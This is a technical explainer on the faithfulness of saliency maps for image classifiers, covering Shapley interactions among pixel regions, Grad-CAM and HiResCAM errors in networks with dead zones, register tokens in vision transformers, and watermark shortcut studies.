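$$I(\{A,B\}) = f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\emptyset)$$

where each $f$ is the output when only the listed regions are visible. This is 12 for the model $12\,x_2x_3$. For the model with the maximum it is $10 - 10 - 10 + 0 = -10$, because the two regions together achieve less than the sum of their separate effects. There is no interaction between pixels 1 and 2 in the contrast model, so the cancellation there comes purely from adding.

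For a larger set $T$, the formula adds and subtracts the outputs for all its subsets:

$$I(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|} f(L)$$

Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend. *H-Sets* (2026) uses it to score sets of interacting features in image classifiers, because the dividend excludes each feature's individual effect.

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, write the Shapley value in terms of interactions. Each interaction is shared equally among its members, and a pixel's Shapley value is the sum of its shares:

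$$\phi(i) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

The reason is easiest to see for an effect that needs every member. When pixels are added one at a time, the whole effect appears when the last member is added, and across all possible orders, each member is last equally often.

This formula explains the lawn's score of 0.225 in the terrier photograph. The dog region alone raised the dog probability by 0.50, and the lawn alone by 0.10. Their interaction was $0.90 - 0.55 - 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.25$. Each region receives half of that, so the dog scores $0.50 + 0.125$ and the lawn $0.10 + 0.125$. More than half of the lawn's score therefore comes from an effect that requires both regions.

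Now suppose that the pixels belong to regions and the software masks whole regions. An interaction between pixels then becomes an interaction between the regions it touches. If $k(T)$ is the number of regions that contain at least one member of $T$, the Shapley value of region $R$ is

$$\phi_R = \sum_{T \cap R \neq \emptyset} \frac{I(T)}{k(T)}$$

This formula doesn't depend on how many pixels each region contributes. For example, suppose a feature needs all 100 of its pixels, and the segmentation puts 99 in the dog region and one in the lawn. Each region gets half the credit, whereas adding up the individual pixels' Shapley values would give the dog 99% and the lawn 1%. Few real features depend on every pixel, so the distortion is usually milder, but a small error in a border can still cause a large error in a score.

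LIME divides interactions differently. With equal weights and many samples, its score is the Banzhaf value from game theory. Zheng and colleagues prove that this value gives each member of an interaction $I(T)/2^{|T|-1}$. With two members, each gets half, as before. With ten, each gets 1/512, because a random mask rarely leaves all nine others visible. If a fine segmentation cuts a feature into ten pieces and the network needs every piece, LIME's scores for them will be close to zero, whereas Shapley values would give each piece a tenth.

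*Shapley Sets* (2023) proposes giving interacting features a single joint score instead of dividing the interaction between them. In the model $12\,x_2x_3$, pixels 2 and 3 would together receive a score of 12.

### When a group's score differs from the sum of its pixels

One can measure the importance of a group of pixels by adding up their individual scores or by scoring the group as one unit. Zheng and colleagues call a difference between the two results a conflict of attributions. They argue that such conflicts are natural and that a good explanation should show where they come from instead of forcing the scores to match.

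They define a new score for a group $S$, which they call a coalition:

$$\varphi(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{|S|}{|T|}\, I(T)$$

The sum includes only interactions that contain the whole group, and the group receives a share in proportion to its size. Their theorem then splits the sum of the pixels' Shapley values into two parts:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi(i) = \varphi(S) + \sum_{\substack{T \cap S \neq \emptyset \\ T \not\supseteq S}} \frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}\, I(T)$$

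The second part comes from interactions that include some but not all of the group's pixels. Without such interactions, the group's score equals the sum of its pixels' scores.

In the model $12\,x_2x_3$, the only interaction contains pixel 2 but not pixel 1, so it covers only part of region A. The coalition score of A is therefore 0, and its pixels' total of 6 comes entirely from the second part. But masking A removes the whole output of 12. A coalition score of 0 therefore means that A doesn't act as a unit, but A can still influence the output. The group of pixels 2 and 3 has a coalition score of 12.

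Zheng and colleagues also distinguish two types of interaction. An AND interaction appears only when all its members are present, as "raining cats and dogs" means heavy rain only with all four words. An OR interaction appears when any member is present and disappears only when all are masked. The model $10\max(x_1,x_3)$ has one OR interaction of 10, but it can also be written with AND interactions only: 10 for pixel 1, 10 for pixel 3 and −10 for the pair. Pixels 1 and 3 have Shapley values of 5 in both descriptions, but the coalition score of the pair is +10 in the first and −10 in the second. To choose between descriptions, Zheng and colleagues use a fitting procedure that looks for the smallest total interaction strength, which here gives the OR version. Their score therefore depends on this extra modelling choice, while the ordinary Shapley value does not.

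The theorem is also narrower than the definition of the conflict suggests, because it applies to the coalition score and not to the Shapley value of a regrouped image. In the model $12\,x_1x_2x_3$, the only interaction gives pixels 1, 2 and 3 a Shapley value of 4 each, so pixels 1 and 2 have a total of 8. Merging pixels 1 and 2 into a single player leaves two players that matter, and each gets 6. The two values for the group, 8 and 6, conflict even though no interaction includes only part of the group. The theorem still holds, because the group's coalition score is $\frac{2}{3} \times 12 = 8$.

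Partial coverage can also occur without a conflict. In the model $12\,x_2x_3$, region A partially covers the interaction, yet its Shapley value as a single player and the sum of its pixels' values are both 6. Partial coverage is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a conflict between ordinary Shapley values. Such a conflict depends on whether a region's proportion of the interaction's pixels, $|T \cap R|/|T|$, differs from an equal share among regions, $1/k(T)$.

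Both 6 and 8 are defensible, because they follow from different assumptions about a group's share. Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014), in *The Shapley Group Value*, study the value of a group that acts as one player. They assume that if all $n$ players are necessary and $c$ of them merge, the merged player gets $1/(n-c+1)$ of the total. For $n = 3$ and $c = 2$, that is one half, or 6 out of 12. They compare this to a vote that must be unanimous, in which a party with many seats has no more power than a party with one. Replacing this assumption with a share of $c/n$, while keeping their others, makes the group's value the sum of its members' individual values, which here is two thirds, or 8 out of 12.

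Flores and colleagues also cite a result by Derks and Tijs on how merging affects a group's score. When a single group of pixels merges, its score can fall below the sum of the pixels' separate scores only if some positive interaction includes at least two of those pixels and at least one outside the group.

The same question arises for data other than images. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove that summing the Shapley values of a group's features gives the same score as computing one Shapley value for the whole group if the model is a sum of separate functions of each group and the groups are statistically independent. They see no reason to prefer the sum when the two scores differ, because it isn't a proper Shapley value for the groups and takes longer to compute. With 50 features in five groups, scoring the groups directly reduces the number of terms by a factor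 of more than $10^{13}$.

In simulations by Jullum and colleagues, products of two features from different groups caused no gap in a linear model. The formula with $k(T)$ predicts this, since each of the two features gets half the credit whether scores are computed by feature or by group. Correlation between the groups did cause a gap, because they use the conditional version of the Shapley value. In a second model, with terms such as $x_1x_5^2$, they report a large gap even for independent features. This is puzzling because each term still involves only two features, so the exact values should agree. Their estimation procedure is a more likely cause than the grouping.

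A region's score in a saliency map depends on how the rest of the image is divided. With the same model and photograph, the same pixels may score 6 under one segmentation and 8 under another.

### Measuring whether pixels form a unit

Zheng and colleagues use their theorem to test whether a proposed group matches something in the network. Each pixel's Shapley value splits into $U_{i,S}$, its share of interactions that contain the whole group $S$, and $U_{i,\bar S}$, its share of interactions that contain only part of the group. The metric $R$ compares their sizes:

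$$R(i) = \frac{|U_{i,S}|}{|U_{i,S}| + |U_{i,\bar S}|}$$

It is 1 if the pixel's score comes entirely from effects that involve the whole group, and 0 if none of it does. Positive and negative interactions may cancel inside $U_{i,S}$ or $U_{i,\bar S}$, so a second metric, $R'$, takes the absolute value of every interaction before adding. The third metric, $Q$, does the same for the group as a whole:

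$$Q(S) = \frac{\sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{|S|}{|T|}\,|I(T)|}{\sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}\,|I(T)|}$$

Here $|I(T)|$ is the sum of the sizes of the AND and OR effects of $T$. Consider the model $4\,x_1x_2 + 12\,x_2x_3$ and region A. Pixel 1 interacts only with pixel 2, so its $R$ is 1. Pixel 2 gets 2 from that interaction and 6 from the one with pixel 3, so its $R$ is $2/8 = 0.25$. The region's $Q$ is $4/(4+6) = 0.4$. Pixels 1 and 2 do interact in this model, but most of A's importance comes from the interaction between pixels 2 and 3, which extends into B.

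To test the metrics, Zheng and colleagues trained small neural networks to reproduce 20 functions made of products like these. They then scored three kinds of variable groups. A group was "faithful" if at least one true interaction included all of its variables and none included only some of them. It was "partly faithful" if some interactions included all of its variables and others only some, and "unfaithful" if interactions included only some of its variables, never all.

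| Type of group | Average $R$ | Average $R'$ | Average $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Partly faithful | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Unfaithful | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

The separation is very clear, but the definitions guarantee it if a network has learned its function well, because the labels and the metrics use the same criterion. The experiment confirms that the metrics can recover known interactions from a trained network, but it is weaker evidence that they will find useful units in a photograph.

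Their image test used two standard networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They divided each image into 8 × 8 regions, chose ten by hand, and compared groups that showed a clear visual concept with random groups. For instance, three regions covering a horse's head had high values, while random groups had low ones. But the regions of a head are also neighbours, which random regions often aren't. A fairer test would compare the head with equally compact groups that mean nothing to a person. The basic units were also squares, so the test can show that certain squares belong together, but not that a feature ends halfway across a square.

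An experiment on the board game Go shows more clearly how far the parts people recognize can differ from those a network learns. Zheng and colleagues looked for strong interactions between stones in KataGo, a powerful Go program, and asked five expert players to assess them. Some groups of interacting stones matched familiar shapes, while others didn't fit the players' intuition, though the players said they had learned something from them.

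The metrics can miss a learned feature because they detect a unit only by its interactions. In the contrast model $10\,x_1 - 10\,x_2$, the two pixels have separate effects and no interaction, so $Q$ is 0 for region A, even though the contrast between two neighbouring pixels is a valid learned feature.

### Features that share pixels

Everything so far might suggest that a good enough segmentation would solve the problem. It would for the model $12\,x_2x_3$, but not for a model with two features that share a pixel:

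$$f^*(x) = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$$

Pixel 2 belongs with pixel 1 in one feature and with pixel 3 in the other. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, prove general results about cases like this. Their theorems concern self-attributing models, which compute a prediction by adding up contributions from stated groups of inputs, so that the explanation is part of the calculation:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta(x)_i\, h(x_{G_i})$$

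Here $G_i$ is a group of inputs, $h$ computes a value from that group alone, and $\theta(x)_i$ is its weight. The group's contribution, $\alpha_i$, is the value times the weight. Groups can be single pixels or larger sets, and they may overlap.

You and colleagues measure how well the contributions match a target function $f^*$ with an insertion error. It starts from an input of zeros, inserts a set of pixels $S$, and compares the change in the target with the contributions of all groups that lie completely inside $S$:

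$$\mathrm{InsErr}(S) = \Big| f^*(x_S) - f^*(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \Big|$$

The total error is the sum of this over every possible $S$. A matching deletion error comes from removing $S$ from the full input and counting every group that loses at least one pixel.

With one contribution per pixel, the smallest possible total insertion error for $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ is 2. One way to reach it is to give pixel 2 a contribution of 1 and the others 0. This correctly predicts the output when any two pixels are inserted. It is off by 1 when pixel 2 is inserted alone, which has no effect, and when all three pixels are inserted, which produces an output of 2.

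Two overlapping groups, one with pixels 1 and 2 and the other with pixels 2 and 3, have no error if each contributes 1. Inserting pixel 1 or pixel 2 alone changes nothing, but inserting both adds 1, so an explanation without error needs a group of exactly those two pixels. By the same argument, it also needs a group of exactly pixels 2 and 3. A segmentation can't contain both groups because they share pixel 2 and its regions never overlap. There are five ways to divide three pixels into non-overlapping regions, and the smallest total error is 2 for every one of them, so even the best segmentation does no better than single pixels.

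The theorem for single inputs covers larger versions of the same function. The function divides the inputs into three sets of equal size and adds the product of all inputs in the first and second sets to the product of all inputs in the second and third. You and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total insertion error of any model with one contribution per input, which they calculate by linear programming. A similar theorem gives a lower bound on the deletion error for a single product of all the inputs. They describe the difficulty as correlated features, but the functions in the proofs contain interactions, and the argument doesn't depend on how often any two pixels occur together in data.

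They also conjecture, from curves fitted to calculations with up to 20 inputs, that the total errors grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Each total runs over all subsets of the inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each added input, so the average error per subset can fall while the total grows. For the single product, the smallest total deletion error is 1 with two inputs, an average of 0.25 over the four subsets. With 20 inputs the fitted curve gives about 185,000, but there are more than a million subsets, so the average is about 0.18. The fitted insertion error grows by only about 22% per added input, so its average also falls. The lower bounds show that single-input contributions can't be exact for these functions, but not that a typical prediction gets worse as images get larger.

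The positive theorem shows that a self-attributing model needs at most $m$ groups to reach zero insertion and deletion error on a polynomial with $m$ terms, where each group is the set of inputs that one term depends on. In terms of interactions, each group contains the members of one AND interaction and its contribution is the size of the effect, so the contributions add up correctly for every possible mask. Any model can have an exact explanation of this kind once the masking is fixed, but the explanation may need many groups. There are $2^d - 1$ non-empty subsets of $d$ pixels, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real network needs only a few of them. Finding a small set of useful groups is therefore a practical problem, and You and colleagues built a system, also called Sum-of-Parts, that learns its groups during training.

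An ordinary image classifier doesn't use its saliency map to compute its prediction, so it is not self-attributing and these theorems don't limit its accuracy. They also don't refute its Shapley values, which only describe average effects. But the three-pixel calculation does apply when someone adds up the scores on a map to predict the effect of masking several parts of the image.

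## Can a map highlight parts of the image the network cannot see?

The internal grid behind a class activation map also partitions the image. In a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, the last grid has 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS* that interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values in the finished map. This smooth blending hides the borders between cells from the viewer.

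### One weight for every position

Grad-CAM usually starts from the activation maps of the last convolutional layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of activation map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $S_c$ the raw score for class $c$. The derivative $\partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score would rise if that one value increased. The method that Selvaraju and colleagues defined averages these derivatives over all $Z$ cells of an activation map:

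$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

This gives each activation map a single weight. At every position, Grad-CAM multiplies the activation maps by their weights, adds them up, and replaces a negative total with zero:

$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The problem arises because Grad-CAM averages the derivatives, which makes $\alpha_k$ the same at every position. Later layers may treat the same activation differently at different positions, and they may ignore some positions completely. Suppose a network has one activation map with two cells. The top cell has the value 2, the bottom cell has the value 4, and the class score is six times the top cell. The derivatives are 6 and 0, so the weight is 3. Grad-CAM gives the top cell $3 \times 2 = 6$ and the bottom cell $3 \times 4 = 12$. The bottom cell gets twice the importance of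 the top cell, even though only the top cell affects the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed multiplying each activation by its own derivative instead:

$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In the example, HiResCAM gives 12 to the top cell and 0 to the bottom one, which add up to the class score of 12. Draelos and Carin prove that the values, including negative ones, add up to the class score, apart from a constant, in any network whose last convolutional layer feeds into a single fully connected layer. That layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of all the activations. They have no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers.

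### A network with a dead zone

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied what Grad-CAM does when a network ignores part of its grid. Their theorem covers a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest activation in each small block, and a final layer with a separate weight for every remaining cell. They set the weights for the lower half of the grid to zero and drew the filters and all other weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero. With more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image isn't completely black, including in the ignored half. The guaranteed minimum for this expected score is larger where the image is brighter.

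In a random network of this kind, the weighted sum at any position is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM replaces the negative sums with zero, so the average over many random networks has to be positive. The theorem therefore shows that nothing in Grad-CAM keeps the ignored half blank, but it doesn't show what a trained network's map would look like.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a modified VGG network on ImageNet. Its last grid of cells has 14 rows, and they fixed the weights connecting the lower nine rows to the next layer at zero. Each cell responds to a wide area of the image, so the five remaining rows still receive information from most of the photograph. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, can't affect the output. They call this strip the dead zone. The correct class was among the network's top five answers for 87.0% of validation images, compared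 with 90.4% for the same network without this change. They think the drop in accuracy was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 test images. Each image shows two animals of the same kind, one of them in the dead zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom strip of another from the same class. The join is visible, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the results to fit.

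Their measure compares the strength of the map in the dead zone with the strength of the whole map:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{dead}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

$\Lambda$ is the enlarged saliency map, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squared values. A correct map would have a $\mu$ of zero. The table shows the averages multiplied by 100.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
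|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| GradCAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Because of the squaring, these numbers are not percentages of the total importance, and a map with the same value everywhere would score 49 (100 times the square root of 0.24). Grad-CAM therefore favoured the part of the image that the network could see, but it still gave the dead zone a substantial score. EigenCAM, which shows the main pattern in the activations without using the class score, did no better than a uniform map.

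ScoreCAM and AblationCAM don't use gradients, but they make the same error as Grad-CAM because they too give each activation map one weight for all positions. ScoreCAM finds the weights by masking the image with each map in turn, and AblationCAM finds them by deleting each map and recording the drop in the class score.

By the functional standard, any importance a map assigns to the dead zone is false. But a viewer would have no reason to doubt a map that highlighted the second animal, because the animal carries information about the label and a person would recognise it immediately.

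### Why HiResCAM leaves too much blank

HiResCAM scores zero in this test because the derivative is exactly zero in the nine masked rows of the grid. Those rows make up 64% of the grid, but the dead zone is only 24% of the image. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the enlarged HiResCAM map was blank from pixel row 89 downwards, which is over 61% of the image.

The cells in the fifth row of the grid cause the discrepancy. The enlarged map draws their scores around pixel rows 65 to 80, but these cells respond to pixels as far down as row 170. The network can therefore use anything between rows 89 and 170, more than a third of the image, even though the HiResCAM map is blank there. Pixels at the edge of the area a cell responds to usually affect it little, so the map may miss only a small influence near row 170.

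HiResCAM's scores for the cells are right, since the later layers don't use the lower nine rows. The error comes from painting each cell's score over the square that matches its position in the grid. Superpixel methods also paint a score over a region, but that region is the one the software masked. A grid cell responds to an area much larger than its square, and neighbouring cells respond to largely the same pixels.

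### Disconnecting part of the image

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built a similar test from two-by-two grids of photographs. In an earlier version of this kind of test, the network processed the whole grid, and a method scored well if its map for a class stayed on the photograph of that class. Rao and colleagues noticed that if the grid contains dogs of two breeds, features of one dog can affect the score for the other breed, so a map that highlights both dogs may be faithful and still score poorly.

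Their solution, DiFull, runs the convolutional layers on each of the four photographs separately and gives each one its own class scores, so no photograph can affect another's scores. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class whether or not the model used it. They tested VGG11 and ResNet18 and computed 2,000 maps per method.

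Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. Gradient methods did not highlight the disconnected photographs, because the derivatives there are zero. Sliding a grey square over the image also worked well, because covering a disconnected photograph does not change the score. Layer-CAM, a class activation method that keeps a separate weight for each position, also avoided the error.

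RISE, which averages the class score over 1,000 random masks, put most of the importance in the right place for only about half the images. A pixel in a disconnected photograph gets credit whenever a mask leaves useful pixels visible elsewhere. Grass gets credit similarly when it shares a region with fur, though RISE's regions are random.

Rao and colleagues accept that DiFull is an artificial setting. In a second test, DiPart, the network processes the whole grid normally, but each class score uses only the grid cells above one photograph. Cells near a border also respond to pixels of the neighbouring photograph, so some information can cross. The results were very similar to those from DiFull. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extends both tests to the larger networks VGG19 and ResNet152. It reports that in DiPart, the methods that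 had passed DiFull gave importance to neighbouring photographs only in a narrow strip along the border.

### Do ordinary networks have this problem?

Nobody deploys a classifier with most of its last grid cut off, so these tests might show errors that never occur in practice. For one large group of networks, this objection is correct. ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet average each activation map over all positions before a single final layer computes the class scores. If $w_k$ is the final layer's weight for activation map $k$, the derivative is the same in every cell:

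$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

Averaging equal derivatives doesn't change them, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the last convolutional layer, as Draelos and Carin prove. Rao and colleagues' test creates the problem in ResNet18 by restricting the network's average to one photograph, which makes the derivative zero in the other three. Their result therefore doesn't show that Grad-CAM credits unused cells in an unmodified ResNet. The final layer in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem has a separate weight for each position, unlike a ResNet's, although they justify using a single final layer by noting that this design has been dominant since ResNet.

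The objection is weaker for networks such as VGG, whose fully connected layers can give each position a different weight. The dead zone is an extreme case of unequal weights, and training can produce milder cases without any mask. Draelos and Carin tested this with variants of ResNet and DenseNet that skip the averaging step and end in one fully connected layer. On 1,449 ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions of the cells for all 20 object classes. They reported the differences as distances between maps, which ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 depending on the class and network. The error does occur in unmasked networks, but its typical size is unclear because these distances are hard to translate into a share of misplaced importance.

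Draelos and Carin also give examples from chest scans in which a network had detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, which could lead a doctor to reject a sound model.

People may not notice such errors, or may even prefer maps that contain them. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had produced each map. For most object classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlighted areas to be larger and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. This makes them useful for finding objects, but they were less faithful to these networks.

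### Background patches in vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide the image into a fixed grid of square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. The model turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. An extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. A common saliency map for these models shows each patch's weight in the last layer's update of the class token.

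The map is reliable only if each patch's token still describes that patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that this is often not the case. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, about 2% of the patch tokens had values roughly ten times as large as the rest. These outliers appeared mostly in uniform background areas and showed up as bright spots on attention maps.

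Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to find out what the outlier tokens contain. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from a normal token and 22.8% of the time from an outlier. But outliers were much better for identifying the subject of the whole image. On a set of aircraft photographs, accuracy was 17.1% from a single normal token, 79.1% from a single outlier and 87.3% from the class token. The token for a bright patch of empty sky may therefore contain information about the aircraft.

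These classifiers show what information the tokens carry, but not whether the model uses it. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) tested this by intervening on OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active at the outlier positions. By changing the activity of a small set of such neurons, they could move the outliers to any patches they chose, and the bright spots on the attention map moved too. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same when they moved the outliers to an extra token outside the image, but fell by about 20% when they switched the neurons off, so the model needs the outliers but their position in the image hardly matters.

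In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues used photographs of objects with misleading words written on them. The words fooled the model 50.5% of the time. Moving outliers onto the patches with the writing reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as covering the writing with a plain colour (7.6%). An outlier can therefore erase the content of its own patch, so the brightest spots on an attention map may mark patches whose content the model has discarded.

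The effect varies between models. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the main experiments and confirmed that outliers, which are unusually large tokens, hold whole-image information in the largest DINOv2 and in two smaller models of other types. The smallest DINOv2 had no clear outliers. In PVT, a transformer that reduces its grid in stages, outliers were worse than normal tokens for identifying the image's subject. In the second-largest DINOv2, some bright spots on the attention maps were not outliers, so removing outliers won't necessarily clean up a map.

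Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, seem to contradict the idea that outlier tokens store whole-image information. They broke the activations of these tokens into separate features and found mostly textures and background. Removing the five most active features changed the model's final representation by only 0.31%. But they used the smallest DINOv2 and defined outliers as the 2.37% of tokens with the largest values, a cutoff that would select tokens in any model. The smallest DINOv2 has no clear outliers, so the result is weak evidence about models that do.

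### Clean maps that leave out the main source

To remove the outliers, Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. Models trained with registers stored the whole-image information in them, and the outliers disappeared from the background. With registers, an object-finding method that relies on DINOv2's internal features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% correct on one standard dataset.

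The attention maps look better too, but Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, show that they can be misleading in a different way. In the last layer, attention gives the class token a sum of two parts:

$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

Here $a$ is the attention weight of a token and $v$ is the information taken from it. The map shows only the weights in the first sum. Lappe and Giese computed the output from each sum alone and compared it with the full output. In the two smaller versions of DINOv2, the patches alone gave nearly the full output. In the two larger versions they didn't, and in the largest the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches did.

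For one photograph, the largest model's map was clean, but the patch part of the output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Lappe and Giese note that not every image shows such a large mismatch. The registers' information also came from the image originally, but the last layer's attention weights can't show which parts it came from. *SAP-ViT* (2026) makes the same point about patch tokens. Attention mixes them repeatedly, so an influential token's position in the last layer needn't match the part of the image that made it influential.

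*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) traces part of the problem to information flowing back from the class token into the patches. Ma and colleagues studied 100 photographs with the second-largest DINOv2 model and selected background patches that received more attention than any patch of the object. These patches first drew unusually heavily on the class token around layers 13 to 15. Their values grew sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate on them around layers 18 to 20. When the researchers blocked the flow from the class token to the patches, the share of the class token's last-layer attention that went to the selected patches fell from 0.286 to 0.115. Partly limiting the flow had smaller effects, which supports a causal link.

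This raised the object's share of attention only from 0.415 to 0.450, while the share of the other background patches rose from 0.221 to 0.301. Even after the repair, the background as a whole received almost as much attention as the object. Some of the attention to the background may reflect real use of the surroundings, but the attention weights alone can't show how much.

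## Do saliency maps follow the model or the visible structure of the image?

The best-known success of saliency maps involves copyright tags on photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 categories of object. One was a convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small local patterns in an image and adds up the evidence. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%. But on one photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost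 ten years.

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the model. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 7.5 and 2.5. The pixels' scores add up to the class score, and a pixel with a negative score counts against the class.

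Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag, and the Fisher vector model no longer classified the picture as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output or its map. These edits are the evidence that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag; the map only suggested where to edit. Researchers call this kind of shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its owner's reactions.

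Later work sometimes relied on the map alone. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a similar experiment with a VGG network and a version of LRP that accounts for uncertainty about the network's weights. The watermark scored highly even in a deliberately cautious map, and the researchers took this as confirmation of the Clever Hans effect. But a watermark is bright and full of sharp edges, so it might score highly even if the model had learned nothing from it.

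### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe tested this possibility in *Feature salience*. They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and added a light, translucent logo with lettering that covered 12% of the pixels. Small convolutional networks then learned to separate cats from dogs under three conditions:

- In the class-linked condition, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
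- In the balanced condition, half of each class had it.
- In the third condition, no training image had it.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, where 0.5 is chance. With watermarks in random positions, the class-linked models scored 0.92 on data with the same link and 0.79 on balanced data. The photographs were otherwise the same, so these models used the watermark. The balanced models scored 0.88 on both datasets.

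Clark, Oliveira and colleagues considered five explanations for a high score on the watermark:

- If informativeness is the cause, the score should be high only for the class-linked models.
- If suppression is the cause, the balanced models should also score it highly, because they need to cancel its effect on the pixels underneath.
- If novelty is the cause, it should stand out most in models that never saw a watermark in training.
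- If visual salience is the cause, meaning brightness or contrast, the score should be high for all three.
- The fifth possibility is some other property that the experiment did not control.

Their measure, relative importance on the watermark (RIW), compares the average importance of a watermark pixel with that of any pixel in the image:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} \bar a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \bar a_i}$$

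$W$ is the set of watermark pixels, $D$ is the number of pixels in the image, and $\bar a_i$ is the average absolute score of pixel $i$ over the three colour channels. An RIW of 1 means the watermark is no more important than the rest of the image. At an RIW of 2, the watermark receives about 24% of the total importance.

The researchers computed maps for 1,440 test photographs, each with and without the watermark. The table gives the average RIW for watermarked photographs of cats when the watermark had a fixed position. Results for dogs were similar.

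| Method | Class-linked in training | Balanced in training | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Deconvolution passes only positive signals back through the network, and Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients. The two LRP variants differ in how they handle negative contributions. On the same cats without the watermark, every average was between 0.99 and 1.24. A Laplace edge filter, which uses no model, gave 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it.

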